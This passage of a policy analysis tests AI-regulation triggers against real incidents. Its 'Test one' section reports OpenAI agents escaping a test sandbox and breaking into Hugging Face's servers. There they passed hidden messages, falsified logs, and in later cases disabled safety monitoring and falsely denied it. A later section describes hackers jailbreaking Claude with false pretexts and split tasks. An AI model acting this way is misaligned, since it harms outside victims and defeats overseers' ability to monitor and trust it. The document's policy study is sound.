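Harm triggers need less guesswork than triggers based on compute, capability or use. Nobody has to decide in advance whether hacking or persuasion is the more dangerous skill, or predict what a training run of 10²⁶ operations will produce. This also means they cause few false alarms. A regulator that is told only about deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses will have few reports to review, and companies have no obligations over dangers that never materialize.

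Supporters can also argue that incident reports show regulators which dangers are real, and that legislators can use the reports to write better rules. The Canary Institute's commentary gives aviation as the model. Pilots who promptly report a near miss usually escape discipline, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can demand evidence.

But much of that learning comes from near misses, which a pure harm trigger leaves out. Suppose one loss of control in 200 injures somebody. Under California's limb, the state would on average first hear of the problem after about 200 failures, while under the FRONTIER Act it should hear of the first. Earlier reporting produces more false alarms, so a definition that provides good evidence for later rules gives up part of the other advantage. The commentary also criticizes the FRONTIER Act for giving officials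 no power to investigate. They would have to rely on what the developer chose to report, whereas the Kill Switch Act provides for subpoenas.

Irreversible harm is the most serious problem for these triggers. Damages cannot undo deaths, and a report filed after a pandemic has begun can at best help to limit it. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in 30 days. SB 53's 24-hour deadline is short enough to be useful, but the 24 hours start only when the developer discovers the incident, and investigators might easily need a month to connect an outbreak to someone's conversations with a model. Emergency orders could come earlier if officials recognised the danger in time, but they do much less once a developer has published a model's weights, because an order to the developer does not delete copies on other people's computers.

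Triggers based on harm can also miss harm that is hard to trace. Suppose that fraudsters use a frontier model to write convincing messages and take $2,000 each from 600,000 people. The total loss of $1.2 billion would exceed California's threshold. But each fraud is arguably its own incident, and people direct the scheme, so it would probably not count as a catastrophic risk. The June draft did not require the damage to come from a single incident, but the FRONTIER Act does. Most of the victims would not sue either, because few could prove which model wrote the message, and a lawyer would cost more than the $2,000 they lost.

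## Test one: AI agents that acted without permission

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face's servers and took private data. The models were running as agents, taking one action after another towards a goal without a person approving the steps. Nobody had told them to attack another company. No injury came to light. California's SB 53 already covered OpenAI.

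### The break-in at Hugging Face

The dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begin two months before the attack.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service, which gradually becomes a message board |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the open internet without permission. An internal team notices activity of this kind before the end of the month |
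| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the internal service. Security staff open an incident, begin repairs and let the tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents get into Hugging Face and spread across its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been hacked |
| 19–20 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
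| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. A week after its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other outside services.

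The agents were looking for the answers to the hacking test. Most of them already had the right answer, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to reject it unless they also found the intended flaw. OpenAI's grader did not check for that, so the break-in did not raise their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from moving private data.

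Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, but the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face informed it. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed first, although agents had been breaking the rules on OpenAI's own systems for about two months.

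OpenAI puts part of the blame on how the models behaved. They rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The rest falls on the company's precautions. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had removed many of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. It also didn't run the monitors on these tests that read models' reasoning in much of its other work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then refined its monitoring methods with the benefit of hindsight.

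### Compute, capability and use

OpenAI had met the compute trigger long before the attack. It was already a large developer under SB 53, and a research model the size of GPT-5.6 Sol probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, though OpenAI's account gives no figure. Mayer Brown (2025) lists the subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover, including security practices to stop anyone from altering or moving the weights of an unreleased model. Those practices don't protect other people's computers from the model, which was the protection needed in July.

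The framework must also address catastrophic risk from internal use, which comes closer to covering this incident. But a safety team could have looked at the hacking test in June and honestly concluded that a break-in at another company would not kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. SB 53's compute trigger applied to the right company in time, but the duty was aimed at much larger events and did not catch this one.

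The capability trigger relied on a measurement that came after the dangerous activity, because OpenAI was running the test to find out how dangerous its models were. Safeguards for a High rating are required only at release, and OpenAI never meant to release this model, so only a Critical rating would have helped. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts saw the attack itself as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. If they were right, the trigger should have applied before the attack, but the evidence for it came from the attack.

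A lower threshold could have worked. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. That rule would have applied to the July tests, and the monitoring it requires addresses one of the causes. It is also easy to administer, because staff only have to compare a new model with one they already know.

The use triggers now in force would have missed the attack because the models had no customer and no listed purpose. A legislator could instead write a trigger for a risky activity, such as running hacking tests with safeguards removed. It would apply before the test began and could require that the agents be isolated and monitored. But the agents first communicated without permission and reached the internet in May, during training runs that were not hacking tests. A trigger limited to hacking tests would have missed the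 first weeks of the problem, when it was easiest to fix.

### Why California required no report

SB 53's harm trigger came up at a hearing of the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

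This is clearly correct for most of the definition. The clauses on weights and loss of control require "death or bodily injury", the clause on catastrophes requires harm from a far larger risk, and neither came to light in July.

The clause on deception is harder to dismiss, since it does not require a victim. The agents passed hidden messages to one another and falsified parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local's report on an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But the clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, and it covers only deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

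KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The outcome therefore depends on the law's wording about catastrophic risk, and a lawyer could credibly argue either side. OpenAI could say that the agents pursued a narrow goal, took little data and came nowhere near killing anyone. The state could answer that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control.

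Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so he had less evidence of deception than later became public. But his office did not change its position. Its spokesperson told Mission Local, for a 9 September article, that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

That is sensible as a general principle, because criminals send fraudulent emails to AI companies as they do to everyone else, and the state has no special reason to hear about each one. But in July the company's own models were the intruders, and a definition could single out that situation without waiting for an injury. If the definition covered only agents that get into systems outside the developer's control, one office could also read all the reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta has referred to dozens of other incidents at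 OpenAI, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed some too. A duty to report every forbidden act inside a test environment would produce far more reports, since one message board alone attracted some 1,200 agents.

Other laws that respond to harm also fit the case poorly. California's data breach law puts the duty to disclose on the hacked company. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, it would likely have been a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But such laws generally require that a person intended to break in, and no one did in this case.

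If the state had treated the July attack as reportable, the 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company had disclosed it publicly. A report would have mattered much more in May. If the law had covered a loss of control that injured nobody, and the clock had started when the internal team noticed the unauthorized internet access, the state would have received a report by the middle of June, about a month before the attack.

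Both conditions are hard to meet. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. SB 53 does not make clear whether the company had "discovered" an incident in May, when only one team had seen the signs. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its clock starts at reasonable belief.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

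Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the incident "would have been covered by SB 1047", the bill that Newsom vetoed. Wiener pointed to its "multiple state pathways". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the bill as of June 2024, three months before the veto. Legislators then amended the bill again, so some details in that document differ from the version Newsom vetoed.

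The June text defines an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways: a covered model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, the theft or escape of model weights, or unauthorized use of a model. Critical harms include mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model autonomously doing what would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it.

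Wiener is probably right that the bill would have made the July attack reportable. The attack matches the descriptions of autonomous behaviour and failed controls very well. Unlike SB 53, the bill did not require an injury or deception, and its definition had no exception for evaluations. It is less clear whether the attack increased the risk of a critical harm. Wiener could argue that it did, because for two and a half days hundreds of agents had growing control over a company's servers with no person directing them, which made serious damage more likely. A sceptic would say that the attack only revealed an existing risk, and that agents looking for test answers on a platform for developers were not close to causing $500 million of damage. Wiener's reading seems better, because a definition that excluded this case would cover very few near misses.

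The report might not have been useful, because the June text gave developers 72 hours from learning of an incident to file it. Counted from 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July, when the public already knew. The bill would also have let the attorney general sue for violations where there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. For a model with $400 million in such costs, the maximum would be $40 million.

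The bill's requirements that applied before an incident matter more for prevention. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to shut it down and write a safety protocol giving reasonable assurance that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The shutdown requirement would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI could already stop the models. It began stopping test runs on the day its alert went off, but until then it did not know that it needed to. The protocol would have had the same limitation as SB 53's framework, because it was aimed at mass casualties and not at a break-in.

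The bill also restricted use of a finished model, but legislators loosened that part. The June text required safeguards before a developer began "using" a covered model, which on its face includes internal use. In the later draft that Legiplex summarizes, the ban on risky use no longer applied to use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI's hacking test looks like an evaluation, so the state would have had to persuade a court that testing dangerous models in a poorly contained environment was not reasonable.

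The yearly outside audit is the requirement most likely to have helped. The June text required an auditor's certificate only from 2028, but the later draft required annual audits from January 2026. An auditor working in the spring could have exposed the gap by asking which tests the company's monitors covered. But the auditor's job was to check compliance with the bill, which largely meant compliance with the developer's own protocol. If the developer had not committed in the protocol to monitoring tests, the auditor might have had nothing to object to.

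Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored the bill, makes a more modest claim than Wiener's. He told Mission Local that passing it would have let California start on mandatory audits and on a duty to take measures against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have put state policy about two years ahead. Those claims are more plausible than the claim that the bill's text would have stopped the attack. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto the bill, said they had no regrets, and Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal level.

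### A website, a health portal and the company's own monitors

In May, autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Nobody outside OpenAI knew the company was involved until early September, when Reuters made the connection, according to Mission Local. SB 53 did not cover this incident either. SB 1047 might not have helped, because it is hard to argue that taking over one website demonstrably raises the risk of mass casualties. The delay of about four months also shows how much the quick disclosure in July depended on the victim, Hugging Face, which had security staff who caught the intrusion and a public blog to announce it on.

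The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal took place in June, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach involved health data and a public service that people depend on, both features of a high-risk use. It still would not have met a use trigger, because such triggers depend on the purpose for which someone adopts a system, and the agent was an intruder. A duty on the hacked organisation would also have failed until the organisation learned of the breach.

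A harm trigger could cover this case if it counted harm to rights as well as physical harm. SB 53 does not, so it doesn't cover a breach of medical records with no physical consequences. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which in the EU include data protection. If the portal had been in Germany and the developer's other duties under the AI Act had applied, the developer would arguably have had to report the incident.

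The incidents disclosed on 20 October had no outside victim. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

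SB 53's deception clause fits this incident better than it fits the Hugging Face attack. The agents interfered with the developer's monitoring, apparently in the course of ordinary work, so the exception for evaluations should not apply. An agent that openly switches off a monitor because it misread an instruction is not being deceptive. The false denial was a lie, but because it came afterwards, it is debatable whether it counts as deception used to subvert the monitoring or only as an attempt to hide the interference.

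The condition about catastrophic risk is again the hardest to judge. If OpenAI's innocent explanation is correct, the cases are little evidence of catastrophic risk, but if nobody knows why the agents acted as they did, worse explanations remain possible. A cautious company would file a report and let the state decide. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one, because such reports are confidential.

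### What OpenAI asked for, and what the state did

OpenAI decided what to publish about these incidents and when. Three days after admitting its role in the Hugging Face attack, it promised a technical report but gave no date, as Fortune (2026) noted. The report took five weeks. OpenAI also invited two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to look into how well the company's safeguards worked or how it responded. They therefore could not examine late May, when OpenAI staff first saw the signs, although an investigator with legal powers would have started there.

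OpenAI's internal rules set a stricter event trigger than any American frontier law. When monitoring software raises one of the most severe alerts, on-call staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Suspicious behaviour can trigger the pause even if nobody has been hurt.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had fought. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for better security throughout development, so that models cannot get around a company's internal controls. *OpenAI wants California to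 toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) described OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

The wording would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's evidence suggests that monitoring might have stopped it. The Medicare breach would probably qualify too. The German website case might not, because an agent can hijack a site without accessing anything confidential. The October cases would fall outside the definition of a serious incident because no third party was involved, though the request about internal controls is directly relevant to them.

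A larger gap is that the proposal would add a duty to monitor, but its published wording does not clearly change which incidents a company must report. If legislators added that duty without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have to detect the next attack of this kind but would still not have to report it to the state.

Law enforcement officials acted without waiting for an amendment. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, asking it to preserve its records and warning that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Bonta opened a California investigation in September. At the start of October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Lecher (2026) reports in *California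 is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the state wants civil penalties and a court order forcing the company to change its practices.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers harm to the community at large. Neither was written with AI in mind or requires 50 casualties. The California Attorney General's Office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that such tests were strictly controlled. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they succeed, a general harm trigger will have covered conduct that the specialised one left out, and the remedy could directly address the cause. But the suit came four months after the attack, and the agents had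 been loose on OpenAI's systems for two months before that.

Legislators intend to revisit SB 53 as well. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law was designed to be updated as threats change. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, complained in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with it. At a second hearing, on 27 October, she promised a comprehensive package of bills for the next session, according to Abridged's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign the bills.

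## Test two: misuse by people and everyday harm

Few recorded AI incidents look like the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents did something nobody had asked for. More often, a person uses an AI system to hurt somebody, or a company or government office uses one carelessly on the public. The four cases below happened under different laws, so we ask both what the rules required at the time and what today's rules would require.

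### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

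The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, informed the authorities and notified affected organisations.

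Anthropic did not name the Claude model, and its training compute is not public. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 32 to 64 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2025, and that 3 to 11 would exceed 10²⁶. Anthropic's leading models were therefore very probably above the European threshold and may have been above the Californian one.

California's threshold had no legal force when Anthropic detected the campaign. Newsom signed SB 53 about two weeks later, and the law took effect in January 2026, a year before New York's RAISE Act, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In Europe, the duties for general-purpose models had begun on 2 August 2025, though *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that the rules on fines had not. Models already on the market by then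 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of newer models above 10²⁵ had to assess and reduce systemic risks. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's Code of Practice names four high-risk areas, including offensive hacking.

If the hackers used a new enough model, the EU's compute trigger applied to the right company and imposed a duty aimed at the right harm. Only enforcement was missing, and it might not have added much, since Anthropic was already watching for misuse and still detected the campaign only after it was under way.

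A capability trigger would have fitted this case better, because the danger came directly from what Claude could do. Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking. The campaign fits OpenAI's High threshold fairly well, which covers automated attacks and requires protections before release. An assessor might still have decided that Claude fell below that threshold, since Anthropic considered Claude's false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

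A use trigger would have put duties on the hackers, who would have ignored them. SB 53 would cover Anthropic, but its harm trigger would not require the company to report the same campaign today, because Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries and nothing like $1 billion of damage. The hackers also approved the main steps, so Claude arguably did not act with "no meaningful human oversight". California could reply that a few minutes of review in several hours of work is not meaningful, but the casualty and damage thresholds would still exclude the case.

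### Sexualized images made with Grok

In late December 2025, an update to Grok, xAI's chatbot, let users turn photographs of real women and minors into sexualized images. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour, which Gomez and colleagues describe as the peak rate. Two weeks at that rate would have produced about 2.25 million images.

Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the UK's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general opened another two days later, according to SpaceDaily's *California begins probe of Musk's Grok over sexualized AI images* (2026). xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The Herald (2026) reports that Malaysia restored access later in January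 after the company added safety measures.

xAI has not published the training compute of the models involved. It was one of the few companies training at the largest scale, so it had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by then. SB 53 came into force on 1 January, in the middle of the episode. If xAI was above the threshold, it owed the law's transparency and reporting duties, and a safety framework too if its revenue was high enough. None of these duties concerns fake nude pictures. The images caused no known bodily injury, involved no theft of weights, and did not put 50 people's lives at risk. The compute trigger probably applied, but its duties were aimed at a different harm. If xAI was in fact below the threshold, the trigger missed because it did not apply, and the women in the pictures were no better protected.

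The EU's rules offered little more. The four high-risk areas in the Code of Practice do not include sexual images. The fundamental-rights part of the EU's definition of a serious incident might cover them, but Gomez and colleagues doubt that it works in practice. Someone would first have to list the relevant laws, decide what counts as a breach of each, and work out what signs of a breach a developer could see in its own data.

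A capability threshold would not have helped either. The frontier safety frameworks described earlier do not set one for realistic images of people, and many image generators can make them. The harm depended on what xAI allowed users to do and where they could do it. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that X had built a version of Grok into its social network, which let many more people make such images. xAI responded by restricting the tool, without anyone having to prove that the model was unusually powerful.

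The triggers that applied came from laws that have little to do with AI. The UK's Online Safety Act puts duties on services where people share content, so it is a kind of use trigger. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), one question for Ofcom is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. The duty to update it applies before anyone is hurt and bears directly on the cause of the harm.

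California's investigation relies on harm triggers. Storyboard18's *xAI faces regulatory scrutiny over Grok’s role in generating sexualised images* (2026) says it concerns laws against distributing non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. In February the UK's data protection regulator began investigating how xAI had handled personal data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Faces Second UK Probe for Grok Sexualized Images* (2026). These laws took effect too late to protect the first victims, but they put pressure on xAI while people were still making the images. The EU's ban on systems that make such images, which would have covered Grok by name or by design, came almost a year after the update.

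### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. He had been talking to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, since the previous September, according to Fortune (2025). His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August. Their *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

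The family argues that GPT-4o's humanlike manner and its tendency to tell users what they want to hear contributed to his death. They say ChatGPT became his confidant, and that OpenAI could have interrupted the conversations and directed him to help. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claim that OpenAI already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

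*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* treats GPT-4o as the largest model of 2024 and counts no model above 10²⁶ that year, so GPT-4o's training compute was probably between the European and American thresholds. The compute trigger missed this case because neither threshold created a relevant duty in April 2025. The EU's rules for general-purpose models were four months away, SB 53 was more than eight months away, and President Trump had already revoked the Biden order.

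SB 53 would apply now, since OpenAI is a large developer under the law, but the company would still not have to report a similar death to California, because the death would involve no stolen weights, loss of control or risk of mass casualties. The EU's definition would cover it, because a single death is enough, though the developer would first have to learn of the death and recognise the connection.

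OpenAI's capability thresholds leave out persuasion, the ability closest to this harm. A persuasion threshold might not have helped anyway, because testers usually judge one answer at a time. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar death, of a 14-year-old who had formed a long attachment to a character on the chatbot service Character.AI. They argue that months of conversation can do serious damage even if no single reply breaks a rule.

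The use triggers written since then fit the case much better. New York's ban on promoting suicide to minors through a companion chatbot and California's new rules on users' ages would both put a duty on OpenAI before any death, provided that their definitions cover a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT. But the states adopted them more than a year after Raine died.

That left ordinary liability, a harm trigger, which applied to OpenAI whatever the size of its model. It could not help Raine, but it can still change how OpenAI designs its products, and the pressure to do so has grown. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued the company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the states' claims resemble those Meta settled in August. Private plaintiffs brought five more suits around the same time.

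### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

During the 2010s, the Dutch tax authorities used a risk classification model to score applications for childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model used nationality in estimating the risk that an application was inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. The government resigned over the scandal.

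Nobody has published the model's training compute. By the rule of thumb, a hypothetical model with 1,000 parameters, trained on a million applications for a thousand passes, would need 6 × 10³ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹² FLOP. One A100 chip could do that in about a fiftieth of a second. A compute threshold low enough to cover such a model would also cover a great deal of ordinary computing.

Capability triggers apply to models that are dangerously good at something. This model flagged the wrong people, and officials acted on its scores. Testing its hacking or biology skills would not have revealed the problem.

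The AI Act did not exist at the time. General laws on discrimination and data protection did, but Amnesty still described such algorithms as unregulated. A similar tool would almost certainly count as high-risk under the Act, because its list covers access to public benefits. The tax office would have the same duties on biased data and human oversight that apply to the CV-screening tool. Those duties address the cause more directly than any other duty in these four cases. However, the EU has postponed them, so the tool would not trigger them even today.

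Harm triggers worked slowly here because the harm was spread across many separate cases. Each family could see only its own dispute with the tax office. It took thousands of such disputes to show that the model and the officials who used it were the problem.

### What a compute threshold could not have fixed

| Case | Compute trigger | Capability trigger | Use trigger | Harm trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
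| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | EU duty may have applied, without fines; SB 53 would now apply but require no report | Would have fitted, but Anthropic had no hacking threshold | None that spies would obey | Too little harm for SB 53 |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | SB 53 probably applied, but to different harms | No threshold for this | UK Online Safety Act applied, with a relevant duty | Image-abuse laws applied while the harm continued |
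| Adam Raine, 2025 | Did not apply; would now, but to different harms | Persuasion left out | None then; newer state laws fit | Liability applied after the death |
| Dutch benefits, 2010s | Did not apply | Did not apply | None then; the AI Act's duty fits but is not yet in force | Worked only after years |

The compute triggers failed in two ways. They did not apply to the Dutch tax office, or to OpenAI in April 2025. They probably applied to xAI, and would now apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the American duties they trigger concern catastrophes rather than the harms in these incidents. A lower threshold would cover more developers but would not change those duties.

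In three of the four cases, the harm depended mainly on the setting and on who was affected: a teenager in distress, women whose photographs were online, and parents who needed a benefit. Duties tied to those settings would have been more useful than duties tied to the model. The laws that applied to xAI and OpenAI were mostly general ones on product safety, online services and sexual images. Similarly, California later had to use its general business law to respond to the Hugging Face attack.

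The espionage campaign was different because it depended on the model's abilities. The hackers could lie about who they were and why they were using the model, so the developer was in the best position to stop them. A capability trigger would have suited this case if it were set at a much lower level of danger than the catastrophes in SB 53.

If use triggers are generally better for everyday harm, they should work for small, specialised systems in public institutions. One of Jiao and colleagues' examples is a hard test. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The setting was clearly sensitive, yet the EU's high-risk list might not cover the detector. The list's education entries mainly concern decisions about students, such as admission and assessment, whereas the detector looked for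 objects. The biometrics entry probably would not apply either, because the detector did not identify people.

SB 53's harm trigger would have missed it too, since nobody was hurt and the system was far from the frontier. The useful duty would have been to have a person check the picture before anyone sent armed police. A use trigger could have imposed that duty, but only if legislators had thought of weapons detectors in schools. Use triggers therefore suit everyday harm better than compute triggers do, but they cover only the dangers that someone anticipated and listed.

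### What incident databases show

Four cases chosen for their prominence cannot show how common each kind of failure is. Several groups have built databases of AI incidents, mostly from news reports, and researchers have started to code them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares what the main databases record. Most of what they code is harms, risks, sectors and those affected, and the paper does not list training compute among the fields. Nobody can therefore directly calculate what share of incidents a 10²⁶ threshold would have covered. Booth adds that the AI's developer is unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. When a scam appears on Facebook, journalists can name Meta, but usually not the tool that made the scam.

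The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify the reports in one of these collections, the AI Incident Database. It places 5 percent of incidents in the EU's prohibited tier and 26 percent in the high-risk tier, leaving about 69 percent outside both. An older version, in the repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, had 3 percent and 35 percent. The exact shares are unstable, but in both versions most incidents fell outside the EU's two strictest tiers. Some of those incidents would still be subject to lighter duties, such as labelling deepfakes.

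The main reason seems to be deliberate misuse. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses June 2026 data in which malicious actors account for 567 of 1,498 incidents, or 38 percent. Failures and limitations of AI systems are next with 314, then discrimination and toxic content with 243. Most of the malicious cases are fraud and scams. Fraudsters, like spies, do not register high-risk uses, so for these incidents a use trigger has to apply to the platform or the toolmaker, as the EU's new ban on nude-image generators does.

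Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children by main cause. They attributed 779 (59 percent) to the way people and organisations deployed, designed or governed the system, 297 (22 percent) to misuse, and 196 (15 percent) to a technical failure of the model. The remaining 59 concerned the handling of private data. This fits the four cases well, because model tests most directly address technical failures, the smallest of the three main groups. But the coders agreed only moderately on causes, and Jiao and colleagues treat those results as provisional. A label such as "misuse" also hides the part that the model's abilities played, since nobody could have made convincing fake nudes of classmates with the image tools of 2015.

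Databases are also a poor guide to harms that happen in private. The MIT data contain only 42 incidents in the human-computer interaction category, which includes harmful relationships with chatbots. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the same kind of harm from usage figures. OpenAI had said that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025, that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week.

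They extended OpenAI's figures to all chatbots in the United States:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a poor response | 60 percent | 33 percent |

Mengesha and colleagues made the strong assumption that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, and OpenAI had measured its models on especially difficult conversations, so the estimated shares of poor responses are probably too high. The direction of change is more reliable. Chatbots seem to have become safer per conversation, while the number of poor responses grew by well over a million.

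This makes a harm trigger hard to write. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions" because they continue at a low level across a large population, with no single event to report. They propose borrowing a method from banks, which track fraud losses and raise the alarm when the losses exceed a set tolerance. A trigger based on the rate of poor responses would not have fired in 2025, but one based on the total number would have. The rate better measures whether a company is making its product safer, while the total better measures how many people need help. A law could use both, but it would first have to require developers to publish comparable figures every month or quarter, which none of the laws discussed so far does.

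The largest study of incidents shows that a trigger based on consequences can also target the wrong harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 incidents from three databases with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. That rule is close to a harm trigger, but the harm it covers is to the company's finances. One language model labelled every incident by type of risk, and a second independently labelled a tenth of them. On a sample of 100, the first model agreed closely with a human coder. Only 1,901 incidents involved a listed company with filings both before and after the event.

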